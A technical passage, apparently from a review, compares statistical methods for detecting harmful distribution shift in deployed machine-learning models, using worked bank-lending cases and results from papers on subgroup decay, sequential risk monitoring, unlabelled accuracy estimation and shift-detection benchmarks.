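A monitor can also summarise the same losses in different ways. In the earlier example, where three loan losses of $2,000 are followed by losses of $1,000, $1,000 and $10,000, the mean doubles and the median halves. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the mean error with the share of cases whose error exceeds a threshold, which they set at or above the median reference error. They simulated 7,273 shifts in four tabular datasets and first applied both standards to the true errors, with no tolerance. The mean standard flagged 1,218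 shifts as harmful and the threshold standard flagged 2,971. Some of the gap may come from one test being more sensitive than the other, but the choice of summary matters a lot.

Average scores also hide how errors are distributed across groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Accuracy could have collapsed for one group of patients even though the overall difference is only two percentage points. Their method, SHIFT, tests the null hypothesis that the model's performance has not got much worse in any sufficiently large subgroup. Users choose the minimum subgroup size, as a share of both samples, and the tolerated rise in loss, τ.

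For a subgroup A, SHIFT splits the rise in loss into two parts:

- covariate shift: E_new[Z_ref | A] − E_ref[Z_ref | A];
- concept shift: E_new[Z_new − Z_ref | A].

Here Z_ref(x) is the model's expected loss at x when labels depend on inputs as they did in the reference data, and Z_new(x) is its expected loss when they depend on inputs as they do now. SHIFT tests each part against τ. It uses some of the data to find the subgroup that seems worst affected and the rest to test that subgroup. Without this split, a search through many subgroups would almost always find one that looks bad by chance.

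In Case D, the forgers are too rare in the reference data to count as a subgroup of their own. But with a minimum subgroup size of 5%, the applicants above x = 1.64 qualify. The model's error rate among them rises from almost zero to 69%, while its overall error rate rises by 8.5 points.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained on census data from Nebraska and then used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, and by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data. For a readmission model transferred between two hospitals, accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the data. The test pointed to the recorded number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, covariate shift no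 longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any subgroup.

Finding the worst subgroup takes more data than measuring the average. In a simulation with 8,000 observations per sample, SHIFT detected a concept shift confined to one subgroup 56% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two kernel tests. The result also depends on the two settings. Requiring subgroups to contain nearly everyone amounts to monitoring the average, while allowing very small ones means there will rarely be enough labels to confirm that any of them got worse.

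### Monitoring the error rate over time

Labels usually arrive a few at a time, and a bank would like to check its model after each batch instead of once a year. Ordinary tests are unreliable when used this way, because the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary lower bound on an average, which should fail (lie above the true value) 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it once per sample, but when they checked it continuously up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs with at least one failure soon exceeded 10%.

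The bank could divide its allowance for false alarms among the checks, for example by giving check i a share proportional to 1/i². With 5% in total, the first check gets 3.0%, the tenth 0.03% and the thirtieth 0.003%, so later checks need extreme evidence to raise an alarm. The scheme is also stricter than necessary because it ignores how much successive checks overlap.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence instead, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with the stated probability:

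1. Before deployment, calculate an upper bound U on the reference risk from held-out labelled cases.
2. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower bound L_t on the average risk since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

If U and the whole sequence L_t each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The losses must be independent and have a known maximum, so a bank that monitors money lost would need to cap the loss on a loan. The shift can be of any kind.

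How tight the bounds are affects which shifts can ever trigger an alarm. The simplest upper bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

U = R̂_ref + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where R̂_ref is the error rate on n reference cases and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 1,000 cases and δ = 2.5%, it adds 4.3 points. If the bank observes an error rate of 14.8% and tolerates five points more, L_t has to exceed 24.1%. Case D, at 23.3%, would probably never set off an alarm, however many labels arrived. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses added only about 2.5 points in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations. The bar would then be 22.3%, which all three harmful cases exceed. Even so, a one-off test would need roughly 1,000 new labels to show that an error rate of 25% is above 22.3%, and a confidence sequence needs more.

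Monitoring the average since deployment also adds a delay. Suppose the shift begins after 1,000 applicants under reference conditions. With a tolerance of five points, the average crosses the limit only after about 950 more applicants in Case A and about 1,420 in Case D, even if every risk is known exactly. Until then, the shift is benign by this definition, although the model is already making far more mistakes.

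Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the risk at each moment instead. Their null hypothesis is that the risk never exceeds a fixed limit r. To test it, they imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. After t observations with losses z₁, …, z_t, the wealth is

M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − r)) · … · (1 + λ_t(z_t − r)),

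where λ_i is the stake, which the gambler sets before seeing z_i. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is never favourable, and the chance that the wealth ever gets that high is at most δ. This guarantee holds even if the observations depend on each other.

With a limit of 10% and a stake of 1, each mistake multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.9. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can expect no gain. At an error rate of 25%, the wealth typically reaches 10, the alarm threshold when δ is 10%, after about 28 cases.

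A fixed stake works badly after a long period of low error. After 1,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, the gambler would need more than 800 cases at 25% to get back to the starting wealth of 1. Timans and colleagues therefore stake nothing while the recent average loss is below the limit, and can base that average on a sliding window of recent cases. They still expect slower detection when a shift comes late.

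They tested the method on a detector of unfamiliar images and on models that give a set of possible answers, including one tested on satellite images from later years than its training data. A plain running average of the losses stayed close to the true risk but raised many false alarms. Among the methods that controlled false alarms, betting had the shortest delays. The comparison is weak evidence against the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, who also use a running average but put confidence bounds around it.

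In this work, the true label for each decision arrives before the next decision. If a bank had to wait years for its labels, the alarm would be accurate but may come after the bank has replaced the model.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a bank cannot estimate its error rate from new, unlabeled applications without assumptions about the shift. Suppose the bank knows the exact reference distribution of inputs and labels and the exact new distribution of inputs. It can work out the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if its assumptions leave just one possibility for how the new labels depend on the inputs. It could then also work out the best possible classifier for the new data, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

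Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions of the required kind. Let p and q stand for the reference and new distributions. Under covariate shift, the new risk is

E_ref[(q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y)],

provided that the reference data cover the new inputs. Under label shift, it is

E_ref[(q(y)/p(y)) · ℓ(f(x), y)],

and the bank can infer q(y) from the new inputs. Each formula reweights labelled reference cases to resemble the new data. The two can give different answers for the same data.

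Suppose that 20% of past borrowers defaulted. The single input x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean −1 for defaulters and 1 for everyone else. The bank uses the best cut-off, −0.69, and has an error rate of 11.2%. The new inputs are distributed as an even mixture of the two groups. If the cause is label shift, half of the new applicants will default, and the error rate is 21.2%. If it is covariate shift, an applicant with a given x defaults as often as before, and the error rate is 15.1%. If the bank tolerates a rise of up to five percentage points, the label shift is harmful and the covariate shift is benign. The bank cannot determine which shift has occurred from unlabelled data, however much it collects.

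Garg and colleagues state that the two answers differ for every classifier in examples like this, but that is slightly too strong. Both formulas would give 15.9% if the groups were equally common in the reference data and the cut-off lay halfway between them. Their general result doesn't depend on that claim, because a method for arbitrary classifiers can't rely on such a coincidence.

The result also applies to the disagreement tests in the previous section. It does not rule out methods that work on common shifts, and Garg and colleagues propose one, average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC finds the confidence level below which the share of reference cases equals the reference error rate. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new cases below that level. In the worked cases, the reference error rate is 14.8%, and the same share of reference applicants lie within 0.186 of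 the decision boundary, so ATC's estimate is the share of new applicants within that distance. The table compares ATC with a simpler estimate, 1 minus the average confidence.

| | Actual error rate | Estimate from average confidence | Estimate from ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A: inputs crowd at the boundary | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| Case B: inputs spread out | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| Case C: labels become noisier | 25.0% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
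| Case D: a new class appears | 23.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Average confidence does better here because the bank's model stays calibrated in Cases A and B. Neural networks seldom stay calibrated, and on image and language benchmarks ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. ATC can tolerate poor calibration, but it assumes that the confidence level chosen on reference data still fits the new data. Some level always gives the right estimate for the new data, but the unlabelled data can't show whether it is the level chosen on reference data.

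### Learning to predict mistakes

Other methods train a second model to predict where the deployed model will be wrong. *Suitability Filter* fits a logistic regression on labelled reference cases that were not used to train or test the deployed model. The regression combines several uncertainty scores, such as confidence, entropy and energy, into a probability that an answer is correct. The filter averages these probabilities over the test data and over a user's unlabelled data, then compares the two averages using a non-inferiority test with a margin. It outputs "suitable" if the model passes and "inconclusive" otherwise.

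The researchers ran about 29,000 experiments on satellite images, online comments and pictures of cells. On the satellite images, the filter detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3%. The method assumes that the estimated probabilities are calibrated on the user's data as well as on the reference data. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without knowing something about the shift. Calibration carries over if the new data come from a subpopulation of the reference data and the estimator is calibrated within every relevant subpopulation. Otherwise, the researchers suggest regular quality checks and a stricter margin.

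With a margin of five points and plenty of data, the filter would correctly return "inconclusive" in Case A and "suitable" in Case B, but it would wrongly return "suitable" in Cases C and D. Those two errors are worse than a missed alarm, because the filter would have certified to the bank that a model is suitable when it gets nearly a quarter of its cases wrong.

Amoukou and colleagues ask less of their second model. It has to separate large errors from small ones, but its predictions of their size can be poor. They choose one threshold for the true error and another for the predicted error, and flag every case whose predicted error is above the second threshold. On labelled reference data, they pick the pair of thresholds that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. After deployment, their lower bound on the share of large errors is

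share of new cases flagged − share of reference cases flagged wrongly − allowances for chance.

They put this bound into a sequential test like that of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on an assumption about the middle term, that cases flagged but actually fine make up no larger a share of the new data than of the reference data. Amoukou and colleagues say that violations are small in realistic settings, and that a large one would require a shift that specifically affects these cases. But a shift that makes all flagged cases more common has the same effect. If the flagged share of applicants rises from 10% to 20% and a fifth of the flags are still wrong, the wrongly flagged share rises from 2% to 4%. The assumption therefore tends to fail under the shifts that the method should detect. The guarantee then no longer holds as stated, though a tolerance could cover the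 error in this example, which is only two percentage points.

The method did well in experiments even though the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. It detected 83% of the simulated shifts that the same test would have flagged as harmful with true labels, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the mean predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. Each version had its own standard of harm, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

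Amoukou and colleagues also trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data and applied it to other states and years. The threshold version of the monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The mean version detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

Zhang and colleagues avoid assumptions about the second model by paying for a few true labels. In their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, a labelling model supplies synthetic labels for a large number of new cases, and a small number of true labels shows how far off the result is. In its simplest form, the estimate of the risk is

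average synthetic loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − synthetic loss) on labelled cases.

Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 20% of 1,500 new applicants, judging by the synthetic labels. On 100 other applicants who also have true labels, its error rate is 18% by the synthetic labels but 25% by the true ones. Adding the 7-point difference to 20% gives an estimate of 27%. This correction removes the labelling model's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad that model is. A bad labelling model only makes the estimate noisier, and the method can then give the synthetic labels less weight, or none.

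How much the synthetic labels help depends on the correlation ρ between the synthetic and the true losses. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases and the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the true loss / n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)).

The experiments used 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one. At that ratio, a correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as adding about 30% more true labels, and a correlation of 0.9 has the same effect as having about four times as many.

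The gains in the experiments were modest. When Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas using only the true labels. A monitor with no labels raised no alarm during the test. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 530. The choice of labelling model made more difference. On average, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model they tried and step 450 with the strongest.

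The false-alarm guarantee, which Zhang and colleagues describe as assumption-free, makes no assumptions about the labelling model or the type of shift, but it does require true labels at every step for a random sample of current cases. A hospital can get such labels by having a specialist review a few of this week's scans, but a bank can't find out today whether this week's borrowers will repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have. If the bank corrected its estimates with old loans or only with approved ones, the correction could be biased.

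### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

A team without current labels can try to recreate the new conditions on old, labelled data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that this requires knowing what has changed. The population may be different, or the software that records it may be faulty. In their example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening time drops when people listen less, and those people are more likely to leave. A faulty join between two tables can also lower it by replacing some listening times with zero, even though subscribers' behaviour hasn't changed.

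Reweighting reference cases, as in the covariate-shift formula, treats every change as a change in the population. Optimal transport instead pairs new records with similar reference records and carries over their labels, which is right if only the recorded values have changed. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

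| | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Table join fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was true, but when the assumption was false, it did worse than assuming no change. Neither method was useful when both changes happened together.

Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two kinds of change separately. They use logs from the data pipeline to find, for instance, how often a join failed, and introduce failures at the same rate into the labelled reference data. They then reweight those data to match the new population, using only variables that the fault did not affect. Finally, they run the model on the altered data and score its answers against the known labels.

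The combined method was tested on 15 prediction tasks with simulated faults. With missing values in the subscriber data, its average error in estimating accuracy was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting, 6.3 for optimal transport and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change was best for estimating the F1 score of a loan default model with missing values.

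The same procedure can show which fault is worth repairing, by undoing one fault at a time in the altered data. In one week of a simulated deployment, the join failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. A faulty mapping of payment types did more damage. If a monitor had ranked the faults by the size of the shift, engineers could have repaired the wrong one.

The method assumes that the team has identified the faults and that, among cases with the same values for the unaffected variables, the other inputs and the labels are distributed as before. In the bank example, the method could reproduce Cases A and B but not Case C. It failed in this way in week 8 of the simulated deployment. The share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled that week, and the model's performance fell sharply even before the researchers added any faults. The estimates did not show this drop,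 and the labels that revealed it would have taken 37 days to arrive.

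## What happens when different scores judge the same shift

Kamulete compared four scores on *iris*, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements of each flower. The task is to predict the species. Kamulete split the flowers into a reference sample of 100 and a new sample of 50, and ran D-SOS on each split with each score: a domain-classifier score, a rarity score from an isolation forest, the residual score, and an uncertainty score (the standard error of a random forest's average prediction). The results are on the scale s = −log₂ p, where p is the p-value. An s of 8 means a p-value of about 0.004, which is the chance of getting eight heads in a row from a fair coin.

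When Kamulete chose the new sample at random, the domain classifier gave an s of about 8, and the other three scores gave little sign of trouble. When the random split kept the species in equal proportions, none of the four scores showed signs of trouble. Kamulete then put the flowers from the densest parts of the data in the new sample, which gives a real-data example of Case A. The rarity score raised no alarm, as expected for such typical flowers, but the residual and uncertainty scores gave fairly strong evidence that the new sample was worse. Two of the species, *versicolor* and *virginica*, overlap in one of the densest regions, so many of the most typical flowers are also the hardest to classify.

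The alarm on the random split is strictly a false alarm, though Kamulete presents it as a response to an essentially benign shift. Both samples were drawn at random from the same 150 flowers, and a valid test gives a result this extreme in about one of every 256 such splits. The densest flowers are better evidence that the choice of score matters, because the shift there was real and the scores still disagreed about it.

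### The same three scores on 62 datasets

Kamulete also compared the domain-classifier, residual and uncertainty scores on 62 classification tasks from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. Each score was tested on 20 random splits per task that kept the classes in proportion, for a total of 3,720 tests. Kamulete estimated a typical s for each score on each dataset and correlated these estimates across datasets. All three scores were highly correlated, and the correlation was strongest between the residual and uncertainty scores.

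The link between residuals and uncertainty makes sense, since a forest's predictions vary most for ambiguous cases, which it also gets wrong most often. But the experiment doesn't show that the two scores are interchangeable for shifts in general, as Kamulete suggests, because it used random splits. These differ only by chance, so labels depended on inputs in the same way in both samples. In Case C, where that relationship changes, the residual score raises an alarm but the uncertainty score doesn't change.

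### Finding unusual inputs and finding wrong predictions

Other studies compare scores on individual cases instead of whole samples. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks to classify skin photographs and breast ultrasound images. The training images contained no rulers or written annotations, but 478 of the test images did. The researchers measured how well each of 16 scores separated marked images from unmarked ones, and wrong diagnoses from correct ones. The table gives AUCs for two of the scores, the model's confidence and the Mahalanobis distance of its features.

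| Images and network | Marked images, confidence | Marked images, distance | Wrong diagnoses, confidence | Wrong diagnoses, distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

Distance was better for finding marked images, and confidence was better for finding wrong diagnoses, though neither worked well for wrong diagnoses. The highest AUC that any of the 16 scores reached for wrong diagnoses was 0.709, and the researchers had tuned that score on the marked images.

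Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the marks out of every image and ran the networks again to find out why confidence had failed to reveal the marks. In some cases the mark had raised the network's confidence, perhaps because it resembled a pattern associated with one diagnosis in the training data.

Guérin and colleagues define the ideal monitor as one that rejects an input exactly when the deployed model gets it wrong, so the ideal changes whenever the model does. "Out-of-distribution", by contrast, has no clear boundary, so someone has to decide, for example, how much brighter a photograph must be before it counts as out-of-distribution.

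One study compared six monitors on two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar, distorted or adversarial images. The monitor that best separated these images from familiar ones did not reliably catch the most errors. Removing the training images that the network misclassified from the data used to fit the monitors also improved them. A misclassified training image usually has features unlike those of its class, and a monitor fitted to it learns to accept similar mistakes.

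Later work has taken up this standard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, uses it partly to avoid defining what is out of distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the inputs to accept as those on which the model is "acceptably accurate", so someone must again choose what is acceptable.

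The strongest argument against counting only errors comes from the edited medical images, where some diagnoses were correct only because of the mark. After Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded low-confidence predictions, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the remaining predictions on marked images. If only errors count, keeping them was right. But they could become wrong at a hospital where doctors place rulers differently, and the error count would not reveal this risk.

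### A simple confidence score against its rivals

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores from four research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. They measured the error rate among answers that pass a score threshold, averaged over all thresholds. The next table compares confidence with Mahalanobis distance for a large pretrained network adapted to CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. Lower values are better.

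| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of familiar classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Distorted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance score helped only with some of the new classes. Across all six datasets in the study, no published method beat the plain confidence score over a realistic range of failures. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the new classes were very different from the old ones, but they did worse than confidence when the classes stayed the same and only the images changed.

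The comparison also depends on how one measures success. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether an answer is right, ranked errors better than a confidence score averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the error rate among accepted answers averaged 6.7% with this method, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet. The averaged score is therefore the better choice for a team that wants fewer undetected mistakes, even though it ranks errors less well.

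Rounding can change the ranking too. When many of a network's confidences are very close to 1, a computer may store them all as exactly 1, which creates ties. On CIFAR-10, the chance that a wrong answer had lower confidence than a right one was 95% with 64-bit numbers, 86% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69% with 16-bit numbers.

All of these studies test whether a score can find wrong answers within a sample. A monitor for adverse shift needs a score that rises when wrong answers become more common. In the reference sample of the worked cases, the closeness score ranks a wrong answer above a right one 83% of the time. In Case C the figure is 72%, so the score would comfortably pass an error-detection benchmark. But its AUC between the old and new samples is exactly 0.5, even though the error rate has risen by ten points.

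### CALD's benchmark of harmful and benign shifts

The benchmark Nguyen and colleagues built for CALD tests whether monitors respond to harm. It covers 14 datasets, seven ordinary tables and seven made by converting images or text into numerical features. The researchers ran CALD with two tabular models, TabPFN and TabICL, and compared it with 15 existing detectors. Each detector received batches of 128 cases and had a threshold that allowed alarms on 5% of unshifted batches.

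The 4.8-point threshold that separates harmful from benign falls in TabPFN's accuracy is the value of

Δ* = √(ln(1/δ)/N),

for N = 1,280 cases and δ = 0.05. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality and limits the chance that sampling noise alone would produce such a fall. Seven of the shifts exceeded the threshold and seven did not. The table averages the published alarm rates over each group.

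| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain classifier | 89% | 91% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| KS tests on the model's probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| Confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Entropy | 96% | 58% |
| Energy | 88% | 70% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
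| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The domain classifier, MMD and nearest-neighbour distance raised alarms about nearly everything. Mahalanobis distance raised alarms more often for benign shifts than for harmful ones. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the centre of all the reference data, raised far fewer alarms for benign shifts but missed a third of the harmful batches.

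CALD with TabICL had the best combination of results, as the paper claims, but its lead over plain confidence comes entirely from one dataset, the census income data. There, the model moves from men to women and gains 9.4 points in accuracy. CALD never raised an alarm on this shift, while confidence always did. On the other six benign shifts, their alarm rates were about the same, at 50% for CALD and 48% for confidence.

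Even the census result depends largely on the direction of the test. CALD's anchor loss separated the women's batches from the men's perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, but the loss usually rose, and CALD raises an alarm only when it falls. A two-sided version would have raised alarms too. For the existing detectors, the researchers adjusted the direction of each score so that its AUC was at least 0.5. If they did the same when they counted alarms, the confidence detector may have raised alarms because the model was more confident in its predictions for women than for men. In that case, a monitor that checks only for falling confidence would not have raised alarms either.

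The benchmark labels shifts as harmful using a definition that has little to do with what a user can tolerate. With ten times as many cases, the same formula would give a threshold of 1.5 points, and four of the seven shifts labeled benign would count as harmful, even if the model and the data distributions stayed the same.

One of the four comes from a Portuguese bank's marketing calls. The reference sample is from the months before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the new sample is from the months after. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points. If the 1,280 cases are independent, that is more than three standard errors, so the fall was almost certainly real. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds whatever the model's accuracy is. CALD with TabICL raised an alarm for every batch of these calls, and all of them count as mistakes in the benchmark.

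On a shift in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell by 4.5 points, which is below the benchmark's 4.8-point threshold for harm. CALD with TabICL raised no alarm on 97% of its batches, and the benchmark counts this as correct. With a four-point threshold, both this shift and the bank shift would count as harmful, so the alarms on the bank data would be correct and the missing alarms on the photographs would be errors. CALD's alarm rate on harmful shifts would fall from 95% to 86%.

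### Reading the pattern of alarms

A team that runs several scores can use the differences between their results to work out what has changed. The next table gives the AUC of each main score on the four worked cases. The disagreement score is 1 if at least one allowed model disagrees with the deployed one and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 observations in each sample, an AUC above about 0.52 would usually raise an alarm at the 5% level.

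| | Case A: inputs crowd at the boundary | Case B: inputs spread out | Case C: labels become noisier | Case D: a new class appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in error rate | +10.2 points | −7.0 points | +10.2 points | +8.5 points |
| Domain classifier | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Rarity | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Disagreement, one cut-off | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
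| Disagreement, up to two cut-offs | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Residual (needs labels) | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| What the pattern suggests | More hard cases of a familiar kind | Unusual cases with confident, correct predictions | Same inputs, different link to the labels | Unusual cases with confident, wrong predictions |

The residual score doesn't distinguish Case A from Case C, because the error rate is the same in both. The other scores do, and the bank should respond differently to each case. In Case A, its model is still the best possible rule and its probabilities are still correct, so retraining would achieve nothing. The bank could pass borderline applicants to a loan officer instead. In Case C, the stated probabilities are too confident, and the bank needs to correct them using data from recent loans.

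Every score that uses only inputs moves in the same direction in Cases B and D, although one shift halves the error rate and the other raises it by more than half. The scores change more in Case B, but in practice the size of the change doesn't help tell the two kinds of shift apart without labels, because a milder spreading of the inputs would give the same rarity AUC as Case D.

As with the domain classifier's ranking in Cases A and B, a few well-chosen labels would distinguish Case B from Case D. Of 1,000 new applicants, the model is wrong about all 20 of the rarest in Case D and almost certainly right about all 20 in Case B. This assumes an investigation can expose a forger straight away. If the bank has to wait for a default, the pattern stays ambiguous until then.

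Changes that happen together can also hide each other. If Cases B and C coincide, the standard deviations of the inputs and of the noise both double, and the error rate remains exactly 14.8%. The shift is neutral under the residual score, adverse under the rarity score, and an improvement under the uncertainty score. The model's average confidence rises to 92.2% while its accuracy stays at 85.2%. A bank that only accepts or refuses loans could reasonably ignore this shift, but one that uses the model's probabilities to set interest rates would undercharge many of its riskier borrowers.

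### Combining several tests

Many teams would rather have a single alarm than a pattern of results to interpret. The simplest way to get one is to test each score separately and raise an alarm if any test rejects. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18.5%. The Bonferroni correction runs each test at 1.25% instead, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% but reduces each test's power. A test that would catch a given shift half the time at the 5% level catches it only about 28% of the time at 1.25%. When scores are strongly correlated, as in Kamulete's OpenML study, the correction is also stricter than necessary.

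Combining tests helps when they miss different shifts. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) combines input tests, which are more sensitive to covariate shift, with a test on the model's outputs designed for label shift. It adapts the tests' significance levels to the dataset. According to the paper, this is more robust when the type of shift is not known in advance.

Combining tests that miss the same shifts helps little. In Pullu and colleagues' rerun of *Failing Loudly*, all three tests detected every combined change of images and labels on MNIST with 1,000 images. But on the adversarial CIFAR-10 images, only MMD detected anything, so counting an alarm from any of the three tests as a detection would not have raised the detection rate above MMD's 7%.

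The Bonferroni correction also doesn't address alarms caused by benign shifts. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever any score does, it treats a sample as worse when it is worse by any one of the standards. In Case B, either the domain classifier or the rarity score alone would trigger the alarm.

The opposite rule is to raise an alarm only when all the tests agree. Nguyen and colleagues propose a version of CALD that requires both a low anchor loss and a fall in average confidence, measured against the probability that the model gives to the true labels in the anchor set. Under this rule, the false-alarm rate can't exceed that of either test alone, so no correction is needed. The confidence requirement can only remove alarms from CALD, which should reduce its alarms about benign shifts but also removes useful ones. In Case D, the forgers raise the model's average confidence, so the combined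 test would raise no alarm even if the anchor loss fell.

### Combining several scores into one

A composite score combines the scores of each observation before any test. Kamulete suggests this as a direction for future work. The scores first need a common scale, because a negative log density and a probability have different units. Reference ranks provide one. Let r be the share of reference applicants who are less rare than a given applicant. The applicant's rank by closeness to the boundary is then 1 − r, and a composite with weight w on rarity is

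w · r + (1 − w) · (1 − r) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1) · r.

The weighted score puts applicants in the same order as the rarity score if w is above one half, and in the same order as the closeness score if w is below one half. A bank that moved w from 0.49 to 0.51 would reverse every verdict. With equal weights, every applicant gets the same score and the monitor can't detect anything. No value of w raises an alarm in both Case A and Case D, and any value that raises one in Case D also raises one in Case B.

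Taking the higher of the two ranks gives an applicant a high score for being either borderline or unusual. This composite still misses the harmful shift in Case A, where the AUC is 0.50 because the gain in borderline applicants and the loss of unusual ones cancel out. It also raises an alarm about the beneficial shift in Case B, with an AUC of 0.67. It does catch Case D, with an AUC of 0.55.

The bank could learn the weights from data, as *Suitability Filter* does when it fits a regression to predict which answers are correct. Nearly all of the model's mistakes on the reference loans are close to the boundary, so the regression would treat distance from the boundary as a sign of a correct answer and rate the forgers as the safest applicants of all. Weights fitted to reference data reflect only the kinds of failure in those data.

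Knowing which failures are possible can help produce a better composite. Suppose the bank scores applicants by closeness to the boundary, but gives the highest score to anyone more than 3 standard deviations away. The AUC is then 0.70 in Case A, 0.43 in Case B and 0.55 in Case D, all in the right direction. Only Case C still goes unnoticed, because no score on inputs can detect it.

The composite's success depends on the cut-off of 3. If the standard deviation of the inputs rose to 4 instead of 2, the composite's AUC would be 0.61, and the bank would get an alarm about a shift that had reduced its error rate to 4%. A higher cut-off would prevent that alarm, but a cut-off above 4 would let the forgers through. To choose a cut-off, the bank has to decide how good an application can look before it becomes suspicious.
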